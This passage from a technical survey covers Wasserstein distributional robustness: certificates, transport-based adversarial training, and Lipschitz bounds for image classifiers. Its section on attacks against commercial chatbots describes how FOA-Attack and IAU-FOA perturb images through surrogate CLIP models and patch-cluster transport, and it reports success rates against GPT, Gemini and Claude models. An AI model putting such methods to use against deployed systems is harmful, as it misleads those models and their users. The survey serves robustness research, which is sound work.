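An example of the construction has two labels, a W₁ budget of ε and a dataset of one input. The first classifier is right everywhere, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.01, except at one point a distance of ε/0.99 from the input, where it is narrowly wrong, with a loss of 0.694. Within the budget, the adversary can move 99% of the mass to that point. The second classifier is right everywhere but has low confidence, with a loss of 0.69.

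| Classifier | Worst error rate | Worst expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, with one error point | 99% | 0.99 × 0.694 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.687 |
| Hesitant, always right | 0% | 0.690 |

The construction works because barely misclassifying a point and barely classifying it correctly give almost the same cross-entropy, just above and just below log 2 ≈ 0.693 respectively. The small share of mass that does not move, where the first classifier is very confident, therefore determines the ranking.

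No ordinary training run would produce either classifier. The theorems allow any measurable scoring function, including one whose answer changes at an isolated point, whereas a standard network's scores vary continuously with the input. A loss can also misrank some pairs of classifiers and still rank most trained networks well. The theorems therefore show that a lower worst-case cross-entropy, even one computed exactly, doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy, but they don't show that training on cross-entropy usually produces poor robust accuracy.

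The study also checked whether accuracy and cross-entropy under attack rank trained networks differently, comparing the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight others. One had higher accuracy under attack than the ResNet-18 but also higher cross-entropy, under all three distances. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because both measures used the candidate points from the nearby-error search. Those points lie just across the boundary, and an adversary maximising cross-entropy would usually go further. The two networks might therefore rank differently on their true worst-case losses.

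A second experiment produced total disagreement, with one network always wrong and the other always right, but each dataset was a single unaltered image chosen to produce that result. Such images can easily exist when there are ten labels. For example, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.49 and another label 0.50 is wrong with a cross-entropy loss of 0.71, while a network that gives the correct label 0.30 and every other label less is right with a loss of 1.20. None of the candidate points was better for the adversary than the original image, so the mismatch between cross-entropy and accuracy in these cases exists without any attack.

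The error count is flat almost everywhere, so it has no useful gradient. WDA therefore finds candidate points by following the gradients of the network's scores, and counts errors only when deciding where to put the mass.

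## Does training against a transport adversary work better?

Training against an adversary that moves the data distribution has made networks more robust in most published tests, but no method combines a strong adversary with a guarantee for deep networks. The method with a proof allows only small movements. Methods that allow larger ones search for the worst case by gradient steps and may miss it, as ordinary adversarial training may.

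### A fixed penalty on movement

Sinha and colleagues train on the dual form of the worst expected loss over a distributional ball. For a deep network, matching the penalty λ to a chosen radius is hard, so they fix λ in advance and accept whatever radius results. With network weights θ and n training examples, they minimise

F(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where φ(θ; x, y) = max over x′ of { ℓ(θ; x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖² }.

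The maximum is easy to find if the penalised loss (the expression in braces) is concave, because gradient ascent then quickly reaches its single peak. The penalty, measured here in squared ℓ2 distance, curves downwards at a rate of 2λ in every direction. If the loss's upward curvature has a limit M, the penalised loss is therefore concave whenever λ > M/2. ReLU networks have no such limit because a ReLU has a kink at zero, so Sinha and colleagues use exponential linear units (ELUs), which are smooth.

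If moving a one-dimensional input by t makes its loss 1 + t + 2t², the loss has curvature 4, so λ must exceed 2.

| λ | Penalised loss | Best move t | Loss after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + t + t² | unlimited | unlimited |
| 3 | 1 + t − t² | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1 + t − 8t² | 0.06 | 1.07 |

The training loop has three steps.

1. Draw a training example and set x′ = x.
2. Raise the penalised loss by gradient ascent on x′. Sinha and colleagues take 15 steps.
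3. Update the weights with the gradient of the loss at x′, treating x′ as fixed, and return to the first step.

Step 3 can ignore how x′ depends on the weights because x′ is at a peak of the penalised loss, where a tiny shift hardly changes that loss. When the concavity condition holds, Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of F shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, apart from an error due to stopping the ascent early. Their training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is typical of adversarial training.

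### A certificate on the worst loss

For any average squared movement ρ, duality also gives the bound

worst expected loss ≤ λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The bound is exact when ρ equals the adversary's average squared movement at this λ. In the example with λ = 3, the adversary moves by 0.5, so the bound, 3ρ + 1.25, equals the true worst loss, 1 + √ρ + 2ρ, at ρ = 0.25.

| ρ | Bound | True worst loss |
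|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 4.00 |

This bound covers a ball around the examples used in the average. To cover a ball around the whole population, Sinha and colleagues add a sampling-error term that depends on the network's complexity. They concede that this term may be too large for security-critical use. Applying the bound to a ball around the test set avoids the term, but the guarantee then covers only those examples.

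The certificate limits the loss, and with cross-entropy this also limits the error rate. A network that misclassifies an input gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that input is at least log 2, or 0.693. If the worst-case expected loss is at most 0.1, the worst-case error rate is at most 0.1/0.693, or about 14%.

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues used a λ of about 0.37, at which the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The other 2% had no guarantee, and the plotted certificate omits sampling error, so it is not a strict proof for the population. Their network was at least 99% accurate on unaltered digits. Under PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, it made fewer errors than networks trained with FGSM, iterated FGSM or PGD at a matching ℓ2 radius.

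The advantage did not extend to strong adversaries. When λ was halved, the penalised loss stopped being strongly concave for over 10% of the images, and the training methods performed more alike. In a separate comparison with networks trained against large ℓ∞ changes, the penalised method did better against small attacks and worse against large ones. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes a heuristic at large budgets.

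They also applied the penalty to reinforcement learning, where a program had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. Ordinary and robust training both succeeded in the original environment. When the pole was twice as heavy, the ordinary program lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one 334. With five times the gravity, they averaged 190 and 399 steps.

### The penalty that leaves the adversary powerless

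The guarantee requires λ > M/2, and nobody can compute M for a large network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that computing even a network's greatest slope is NP-hard, and that upper bounds on it reach about a million for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Bounding the curvature is generally at least as hard.

A safe λ can make the adversary almost useless. If the penalised loss is concave and the original loss has a gradient of size g at the original input, the peak of the penalised loss lies within g/(2λ − M) of that input. In the one-dimensional example, g = 1 and M = 4, so λ = 10 allows a move of 1/16. If M and λ were both a million, an input with a gradient of 10 could move by at most 0.00001, and training would be practically the same as ordinary training.

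Because the upper bound is loose, the loss may curve less sharply than this near real images, and a modest λ was enough for nearly all MNIST digits. But Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that, in practice, a powerful adversary requires a λ well below M. The trainer then has to search a loss with many peaks, so the certificate may not hold.

Fixing λ also leaves the radius uncontrolled, because the same penalty produces smaller movements as training flattens the loss. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, keep the radius fixed, but their theory requires a loss built from pieces that are convex in the model's parameters and concave in the data, a condition deep classifiers do not meet. They tested the method on inventory decisions.

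### Sharing the budget in standard training methods

Another approach keeps an established training method and changes only the adversary's budget. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, show that PGD training and two popular variants, TRADES and MART, are special cases of a distributional problem. TRADES adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered images:

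J(x, x′, y) = ℓ(f(x), y) + β · D(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the network's output, D measures the difference and β sets its weight. The adversary chooses a transport plan between original and altered images that maximises the average of J. Under a W∞ limit, this is ordinary TRADES. Under a W₂ limit, the adversary can share the budget across images. Bui and colleagues found that their distributional versions were more robust than the standard ones.

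Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a W₂ version of TRADES that works with a chosen radius. They generate altered images with Wasserstein PGD and the rectified loss, but update the weights with cross-entropy. The rectified loss is flat on misclassified images, so the network would learn nothing from them if that loss were also used for the updates.

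A shared budget is awkward to use in training because each step uses only a small batch, while the right allocation depends on every image. For each batch, the method estimates the typical gradient size from a random tenth of the training set. A batch whose root mean square gradient is twice the estimate gets twice the radius.

They used this method to fine-tune five CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted per-image attacks, making up to 20 passes through the original training data. The table gives percentage accuracies under 20-step attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

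| Network | Extra data in original training | W∞: before | After | W₂: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES | none | 57.1 | 60.0 | 43.0 | 50.5 |
| Chen and Lee | none | 60.1 | 62.1 | 43.8 | 53.4 |
| Gowal and colleagues | external photographs | 66.4 | 63.4 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| Cui and colleagues | 20 million synthetic images | 70.9 | 68.7 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million synthetic images | 70.6 | 69.2 | 52.1 | 55.9 |

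Accuracy under the W₂ attack rose for all five networks, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1 to 4 points. The three networks originally trained with extra data also lost per-image robustness, perhaps because the fine-tuning used only the original images. Bai, He and colleagues suggest training from scratch against both adversaries, which would take much more computation.

Some of the gain may depend on the evaluation using nearly the same W₂ attack as training. Attacks that search for nearby errors have since proved stronger on other networks. The experiment also had no control network fine-tuned for the same time with ordinary TRADES. Per-image robustness rose in the first two networks, so extra training alone may have helped.

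*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes a similarly named method with a different adversary. The method learns a distribution of adversarial examples around each image and uses an entropy term to keep it varied, but the adversary does not share a Wasserstein budget across the dataset.

### Smoothing the worst case

The worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball around a dataset usually consists of isolated points. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) replaces the Wasserstein distance with its entropically regularised version, which forces the adversary to spread each example's probability over many altered inputs. The transport plan here moves probability between inputs rather than mass between pixels.

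*A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2022) gives the form of the worst distribution. With a transport cost c, the probability that starts at x arrives at x′ with a density proportional to

exp( (ℓ(θ; x′, y) − λc(x, x′)) / τ ),

where τ controls the smoothing. In the one-dimensional example with λ = 3 and squared distance as the cost, this is a bell curve centred on a move of 0.5, with variance τ/2. As τ shrinks, the curve narrows around the single adversarial example that Sinha and colleagues' method would find. If the loss were constant, the curve would instead be centred on the original input. *Non-Convex Robust Hypothesis Testing using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2024) likewise shows that, for a squared-distance cost, the reference distribution is Gaussian noise around each input. Sinkhorn DRO therefore lies between training on noisy copies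 and training on adversarial examples.

The formula doesn't require a concave loss. If the penalised loss has two peaks of the same width and one is 0.1 higher, the higher peak gets exp(0.1/τ) times as much probability, or about 7.4 times as much when τ = 0.05. But the trainer has to draw samples from this distribution, and a sampler that starts at the original image may find one peak and never reach the other.

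Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran into a related problem on CIFAR-10, where the usual estimator for Sinkhorn DRO was too noisy. They replaced it with a sampler that follows the gradient with added random noise, and drew eight samples per image. In *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang (2025) notes that earlier methods recover the worst-case distribution only indirectly, and that their theory often assumes a bounded loss. Wang's algorithms compute the model and the worst-case distribution together.

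### When an adversary wastes movement

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues keep the penalised objective but use optimal transport to improve the search for its maximum. They use the term *particle ascent* for running gradient ascent independently from each example. This method can stop at a poor local maximum, and comparing where several examples end up can sometimes reveal this.

In their two-dimensional example, two inputs start at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the loss has peaks of 200 near (6, 2) and 500 near (−6, −2). With λ = 3, particle ascent moves the first input to (2.17, 1.98) and the second to (−3.96, −2.00), so each crosses to the side where the other began. Swapping the destinations would give the same two altered points with less total movement.

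| Destinations | Average squared movement | Average loss | Average penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle ascent | 18.3 | 314 | 259 |
| Exchanged | 14.0 | 314 | 272 |
| Both inputs at (−3.96, −2.00) | 21.7 | 469 | 403 |

A map is *cyclically monotone* if reassigning its destinations among the starting points cannot reduce the total squared distance. The *Monge gap* measures how far a map falls short of this, as the average squared movement minus the squared W₂ distance between the original and altered datasets. In the example, the gap is 18.3 − 14.0 = 4.3. The adversary's penalised loss is below its maximum by at least λ times the gap, here 3 × 4.3 = 12.9, because another plan would produce the same altered data with less squared movement.

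If particle ascent found the highest peak for every example, the gap would be zero, so a nonzero gap shows that the search failed somewhere. A zero gap doesn't prove that the search succeeded, because an adversary that moves nothing also has a zero gap. Exchanging the destinations of two examples with the same label doesn't change the training data, so the network learns nothing new from the exchange. The large gain in the table comes from letting both inputs use the better destination.

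*Multi-start particle ascent* applies this idea across a batch. After some gradient steps, the method evaluates each example's penalised loss at every altered point in the batch, then continues the ascent from the point where that loss is highest. On CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran three rounds of ten steps, with a reassignment before each round and one at the end. They prove that, for any λ, the result approaches the global maximum as the batch grows, but a batch of 256 images covers very little of a 3,072-dimensional space.

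### Maps from convex functions

Their second method trains another neural network to act as the adversary. A classical theorem states that a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it follows the slopes of a convex function ψ, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. For any two inputs a and b, convexity implies

(∇ψ(a) − ∇ψ(b)) · (a − b) ≥ 0.

For the two inputs in the example, the left side is −4.3, so no convex function could have sent them to those destinations.

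An *input-convex network* has positive weights between its layers and convex, increasing activation functions, so its output is a convex function of its input. The adversary uses such a network, ψ, to move each image x to ∇ψ(x). Training starts near the map given by ψ(x) = ½‖x‖², which leaves every image unchanged. For each batch, the trainer adjusts ψ to raise the average penalised loss, then updates the classifier on the altered images. Unlike particle ascent, the adversary keeps what it learned from earlier batches.

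### Results on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary images, then continued training it with each method for 50 epochs. They attacked each image separately at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so the AutoAttack column measures per-image robustness, not robustness over a W₂ ball. The corruption test covers 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five severity levels.

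| Training method | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Corruptions, average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.2 | 81.9 | not given |
| Standard adversarial | 90.1 | 50.3 | 79.9 | 659 |
| Particle ascent | 90.1 | 48.9 | 79.2 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.0 | 49.6 | 79.4 | 6,241 |
| Unconstrained network as adversary | 89.5 | 44.3 | 77.3 | 11,051 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.4 | 54.5 | 83.2 | 3,612 |
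| Input-convex network as adversary | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.8 | 4,037 |

The input-convex method was 7.4 points more accurate than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, and was also more accurate on unaltered images. It took about six times as long. The paper describes the times as totals in one place and as times per pass in another, so only their ratios are reliable. The paper reports no error bars for the accuracies.

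The new methods also beat ordinary training on corrupted images, mainly when the damage was severe. At the highest severity, accuracy was 68.4% with ordinary training, 74.5% with multi-start ascent and 74.0% with the input-convex method. The new methods did not beat ordinary training on natural distribution shift. On two newly collected test sets, ordinary training scored 87.1% to the input-convex method's 82.6% (CIFAR-10.1) and 83.1% to its 80.1% (CIFAR-10.2).

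Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues link the gains to a reduction in wasted movement, since the two most robust networks had the smallest Monge gaps. But with photographs, there is very little wasted movement to remove. If no image moves further than 0.5, swapping two images' destinations can reduce movement only when the originals are less than 1 apart. For CIFAR-10, that means a root mean square difference of under 5 brightness levels out of 255, so the photographs would have to be almost identical. The penalty for movement is also too large for one image to take over another's altered version. With the λ of 30 used here, a move of length 2 adds a penalty of 120, far more than cross-entropy normally rises.

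The measured gaps support this doubt. Standard adversarial training had a gap of 0.0008, compared with a squared movement of up to 0.25 per image. The true gap may be even smaller, because 0.0008 comes from a Sinkhorn approximation that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe as an upper bound. Sinkhorn DRO had a larger gap than particle ascent but slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack.

Other differences may explain more of the improvement. Multi-start ascent took 30 steps of fixed size, while particle ascent took 20 of adaptive size. The input-convex method was 13.4 points more robust than the unconstrained network of the same depth and width, which is the most useful comparison. This suggests that convexity helps, perhaps by making the map more regular between training images, although the input-convex network also had a specially designed starting point.

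Reassignment makes more sense when the data have few dimensions. In a second cart-and-pole experiment, the adversary changed only the pole's mass and length, so a batch of 64 examples covered the possibilities fairly densely. The program had to balance the pole for up to 1,000 steps. With a heavier pole, it lasted an average of 279 steps using particle ascent, 426 using multi-start ascent and 725 using the input-convex method. The baselines were weak, however, since the ordinary program lasted only 186 steps even in the original environment.

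The CIFAR-10 accuracies are also low compared with specialised robust training. The RobustBench networks in Bai and colleagues' 2023 tests averaged 75.8% under AutoAttack at the same ℓ2 radius, 18 points above the input-convex method. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues were not trying to build a state-of-the-art training pipeline, and they expect their adversaries to combine well with the techniques such pipelines use. They have not tested the combination, so it is unclear how much of the 7-point gain would remain.

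## What does transport add as a loss on network features?

Transport can also be a loss function inside an ordinary ℓp threat model. Attacks and training methods that use such a loss have often outperformed simpler ones, but few experiments separate the effect of transport from that of comparing sets of features in general. The most direct comparison relied on attacks that badly overestimated robustness.

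### A loss built from a transport plan

A network turns an image into a *feature vector*, a list of numbers computed in one of its later layers. Take n feature vectors a₁, …, aₙ from clean images and b₁, …, bₙ from their perturbed copies, and give each vector a mass of 1/n. A common cost for matching two vectors is one minus their cosine similarity:

The cost of matching feature vectors aᵢ and bⱼ is their cosine distance, Cᵢⱼ = 1 − (aᵢ · bⱼ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖). The loss is the minimum of ⟨Π, C⟩ over transport plans Π whose rows and columns each sum to 1/n.

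The Sinkhorn iteration finds an approximate transport plan Π. With Π held fixed, the gradient of the loss is Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ ∇Cᵢⱼ, so the plan only weights the cost gradient of each pair.

Suppose two clean images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their perturbed copies have features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The costs are

| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| First clean image | 0.4 | 0.2 |
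| Second clean image | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Matching each image with its own copy gives a loss of 0.4, and averaging all four pairs gives 0.3. The optimal plan matches each image with the other's copy, which gives a loss of 0.2. With entropic regularisation at λ = 10, the plan puts 88% of the mass on those two pairs, and the loss is 0.224.

A transport loss does not define a Wasserstein ball, because the attacker still has an ℓp budget for each image. It does not give a certificate either. If the perturbation swapped the two images' clean feature vectors, the transport loss would be zero, but the network would give each image the other's label.

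### Pushing a batch's features apart

*Feature scattering*, which Zhang and Wang (2019) introduced in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, uses this loss to make training examples. Ordinary adversarial training uses the correct label to choose each perturbation. The perturbation can then become so closely tied to the label that the network learns to read the label from it, a problem known as label leaking. Feature scattering chooses perturbations without labels:

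1. Start each image in the batch at a random point within 8/255 of the original in ℓ∞ distance.
2. Compute a Sinkhorn plan between the clean and perturbed features.
3. Take one gradient step on the perturbed images to raise the transport cost, and return to the ℓ∞ ball.
4. Update the network with cross-entropy on the perturbed images and their correct labels.

The adversary maximises one quantity and the trainer minimises another, so the network doesn't train on the images with the highest classification loss.

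Zhang and Wang reported that their network kept 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, 25.6 points more than plain adversarial training. Accuracy was 60.6% under their strongest test, a 100-step attack on the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels.

Croce and Hein (2020) later tested the network with AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The network's accuracy fell to 36.6%, below the 44.0% of a network trained with plain adversarial training.

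The choice of loss explains much of the difference. PGD with automatic step sizes left 64.4% accuracy with cross-entropy and 49.0% with the difference of logits ratio. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn with this ratio reduced accuracy to 37.3%. Croce and Hein explain that the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when a network is very confident. Zhang and Wang smoothed the training labels heavily, which discourages such confidence, so here the gradient may have been misleading rather than vanished.

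Their paper also contains the most direct test of transport against other ways of matching, in which they changed only the plan. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Matching | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps | Score-gap attack, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image with its own copy | 87.4 | 56.0 | 50.6 |
| All pairs equally | 90.0 | 54.7 | 51.4 |
| Transport plan | 90.0 | 68.6 | 60.6 |

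Transport leads by about 9 points under the stronger attack, but that attack overestimated the transport version's accuracy by 24 points, so the lead may not be real. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack only on the transport version, so the ranking under AutoAttack is unknown.

### Pulling clean and adversarial features together

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, use transport in the opposite direction. Their *Sinkhorn adversarial training* (SAT) creates adversarial examples with ordinary PGD, then trains the network to keep the adversarial features close to the clean ones. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to Sinkhorn DRO, whose adversary moves the data distribution. The training loss is

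cross-entropy on the adversarial images + S_σ(clean features, adversarial features),
where S_σ(α, β) = W_σ(α, β) − ½ W_σ(α, α) − ½ W_σ(β, β).

W_σ is the entropically regularised transport cost with squared ℓ2 distance between features, and a larger σ means more entropy. Entropy spreads out even the plan from a set to itself, giving it a positive cost. The two subtracted terms correct for this, so identical sets have a distance of zero. The cross-entropy term is needed because S_σ alone does not penalise swapping features between images.

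Varying σ tests what transport contributes. As σ approaches zero, S_σ becomes the exact transport cost. As σ grows, the plan stops depending on distance, and S_σ approaches the squared distance between the two average feature vectors, which involves no matching. The next table gives accuracy under 10-step PGD, averaged over all ℓ∞ radii from zero to 16/255 or 30/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, to 16 | CIFAR-10, to 30 | CIFAR-100, to 16 | CIFAR-100, to 30 |
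|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, σ = 0.01 | 36.4 | 25.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| SAT, σ = 0.1 | 39.9 | 28.2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| SAT, σ = 1 | 44.3 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 19.8 |
| SAT, σ = 10 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 18.1 |
| SAT, σ = 100 | 44.4 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 17.3 |
| Plain adversarial | 44.2 | 26.5 | 27.3 | 16.1 |

The settings closest to exact transport did worst over radii up to 16/255, and on CIFAR-100 they failed almost completely. This may be partly because every setting used 50 Sinkhorn iterations, and a plan with little entropy needs more. At σ = 1, some matching seems to help, mostly against large perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the gain over plain adversarial training is 0.1 points for radii up to 16/255 and 3.2 points for radii up to 30/255, where the perturbations are clearly visible. The CIFAR-100 gains are harder to interpret because SAT trained for 400 passes through the data and the plain method for 200.

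Unlike feature scattering, SAT held up under AutoAttack. *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (Le, Tariq and Woo, 2023) trained several defences on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs each and averaged three runs. SAT kept 50.7% accuracy, against 45.8% for plain adversarial training. But TRADES, which compares each image only with its own altered copy, reached 52.1%. A penalty on feature changes therefore helps, but it doesn't need a transport plan.

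Le and colleagues' own method reached 52.6%. It uses the *sliced Wasserstein distance*, which projects the features onto random lines, finds the optimal plan on each line by sorting, and averages the results. The method also penalises how steeply the network's outputs change with its inputs, so we can't credit the half-point gain over TRADES to transport alone. *SemRoDe* (2024) describes a Sinkhorn loss between clean and adversarial features for language models, where the attacker changes words instead of pixels.

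### Making attacks transfer between models

An attacker often can't compute gradients for the target model. One solution is to perturb an image so that it fools a *surrogate*, a model whose gradients are available, and hope that it also fools the target. A perturbation that relies too much on the surrogate's peculiarities will not transfer.

*OT-Attack* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses transport to attack models that match images with captions. The attack makes several resized and flipped views of an image and computes a transport plan between the features of the views and those of the captions. It then changes the image by up to 2/255 per pixel to raise the transport cost, and alters a word in the text. An earlier method, the set-level guidance attack, averages the similarity of all pairs. Han and colleagues argue that an enlarged view may show only what one caption describes, so a plan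 should give that pair more weight.

The experiments covered four models: ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP. On the Flickr30K photographs, transport-based attacks built on ALBEF made TCL fail to retrieve a correct caption in 52.4% of cases, compared with 45.4% for the averaging method. When the attacks were built on TCL and tested on ALBEF, the rates were 57.3% and 48.9%. When they were built on one version of CLIP and tested on TCL, the rate was 14.9% for both methods.

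The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transport. OT-Attack used six image sizes and added flips, while the averaging method used five sizes. Han and colleagues chose the extra views because those views made the averaging method overfit, so transport may make more views usable. A fair test would run both methods on the same views, at the best number for each. Diverse search may also help without transport. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit it for their attack's better transfer in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*.

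### Attacks on commercial chatbots

Later attacks alter an image so that a chatbot describes a different image chosen by the attacker. *FOA-Attack*, from Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, uses three CLIP models as surrogates and allows changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. It groups the features of image patches into a few clusters, then lowers the transport cost between the attacked image's clusters and the target image's. A second loss term aligns features that describe each image as a whole. An attack succeeds if a language model rates the chatbot's descriptions of the two images as similar enough.

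FOA-Attack succeeded on 75.1% of images against GPT-4o, 77.3% against GPT-4.1 and 53.4% against Gemini 2.0, but only 11.9% against Claude 3.5 and 15.8% against Claude 3.7. The strongest competing attack, M-Attack, reached 60.3% on GPT-4o and 6.0% on Claude 3.5.

The ablation shows a smaller contribution from transport than these figures suggest. FOA-Attack starts with three clusters and retries with five if that fails. The table gives success rates on 100 images.

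| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 73 | 10 |
| FOA-Attack without the transport term | 76 | 12 |
| FOA-Attack, three clusters only | 76 | 12 |
| FOA-Attack, second attempt with five clusters | 81 | 16 |

With a single attempt, the transport term made no difference to the success rate. The version without the term has no clusters to increase between attempts, so it probably had only one attempt. The extra successes with the term may therefore come from retrying.

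*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for matching patches. It describes a successor, *IAU-FOA*, which uses ten clusters throughout, five surrogates and unbalanced transport, so a cluster with no good counterpart can send less than its full mass. IAU-FOA also optimises the perturbation over copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance. The table gives success rates on 1,000 image pairs. MPCAttack, the strongest rival on average, combines features from several kinds of vision model.

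| Target | FOA-Attack | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.0 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.0 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.1 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 68.3 | 75.6 |

In an ablation with 100 pairs on each of six commercial models, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. Removing the patch comparison lowered the rate to 69.2%, and removing the brightness and colour changes lowered it to 67.5%. Replacing the unbalanced plan with an ordinary one lowered the rate only to 81.2%. The unbalanced plan helped only when its penalties depended on how well each cluster matched. On three of the models, ordinary transport averaged 82.3%, unbalanced transport with fixed penalties 82.0%, and unbalanced transport with adaptive penalties 86.0%.

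Comparing patches clearly helps this attack, but the experiments don't show that the comparison has to use transport, because they include no version that weights all pairs of clusters equally or matches each cluster with its nearest counterpart. Jia and colleagues prove that one gradient step with a transport plan can bring the image closer to the target picture in the chatbot's representation than a step with equal weights can. The proof assumes that every cluster has one true counterpart, that the surrogate's costs identify it, and that aligning true counterparts helps the attack on the chatbot while aligning other pairs hurts it. Under those assumptions, nearest-counterpart matching would also beat equal weights.

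## What can Lipschitz bounds guarantee over a Wasserstein ball?

A limit on the slope of the loss gives the simplest certificate for the distributional ball. Suppose that, for each label, the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Dividing the loss by L makes it 1-Lipschitz. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, its averages under the reference distribution P and another distribution Q then differ by at most W₁(P, Q). Multiplying by L again gives

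worst expected loss over the W₁ ball of radius ε ≤ mean loss on P + Lε.

If the mean loss is 0.3, L = 2 and ε = 0.05, the worst expected loss is at most 0.3 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.4. The bound also holds for W₂ and W∞ balls of the same radius, because the W₁ ball contains them.

Strong duality leads to the same result. If the penalty per unit of distance is λ = L, moving an input never raises its loss by more than the penalty, so the adversary gains nothing by moving it. The dual formula then reduces to Lε plus the mean loss. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues needs a bound on the loss's curvature instead, because it penalizes squared distance.

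### From loss to error rate

The error count jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. If a classifier gets every input right but each one is 0.001 from the boundary, a W₁ budget of 0.001 is enough to raise the error rate from zero to 100%.

A bound on cross-entropy, such as the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, still limits the error rate. But if the worst expected loss is 0.4, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 0.4/log 2, or about 58%.

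A loss designed for the purpose can do better. Take two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and a score f(x) whose sign gives the predicted label. Define a *ramp loss* that is 1 when the prediction is wrong and falls in a straight line to 0 as y·f(x) rises from 0 to a margin m. This loss is never below the error count. If the slope of f is at most K, the slope of the ramp loss is at most K/m, so

worst error rate ≤ mean ramp loss + Kε/m.

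With K = 1, m = 0.5, a mean ramp loss of 0.12 and ε = 0.05, the error rate is at most 0.12 + Kε/m = 22%. A wider margin m shrinks Kε/m but raises the mean ramp loss, because more inputs fall inside the margin. The bound is useful only when K is small.

### Why the constant is usually too large

The usual bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants, which can be too large because the layers may not all stretch the same change by their maximum amount. For example, a small network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| has two layers, with weights (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each layer can stretch a change by up to √2, so the bound is 2, but the true constant is 1 because the two ReLUs are never active together. Ten copies in a row still compute |x|, but the bound grows to 1,024. For AlexNet, where such bounds reach about a million, a W₁ radius of one millionth would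 add 1 to the guaranteed upper bound on the loss.

An earlier version of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* derived tighter certificates from the activation patterns of ReLU networks. When the set of active ReLUs is fixed, the network is linear and its slope is easy to compute. In the |x| network, the slope is 1 or −1 when one ReLU is active and 0 when both are, so the largest absolute slope over all patterns is 1, which is the correct Lipschitz constant.

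However, some patterns never occur, so checking every pattern gives only an upper bound. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, which has slope 1, but the impossible pattern with both ReLUs active would have slope 2. The number of patterns also doubles with each ReLU, so 100 ReLUs have about 10³⁰ patterns. The earlier version demonstrated the certificate on a tiny network.

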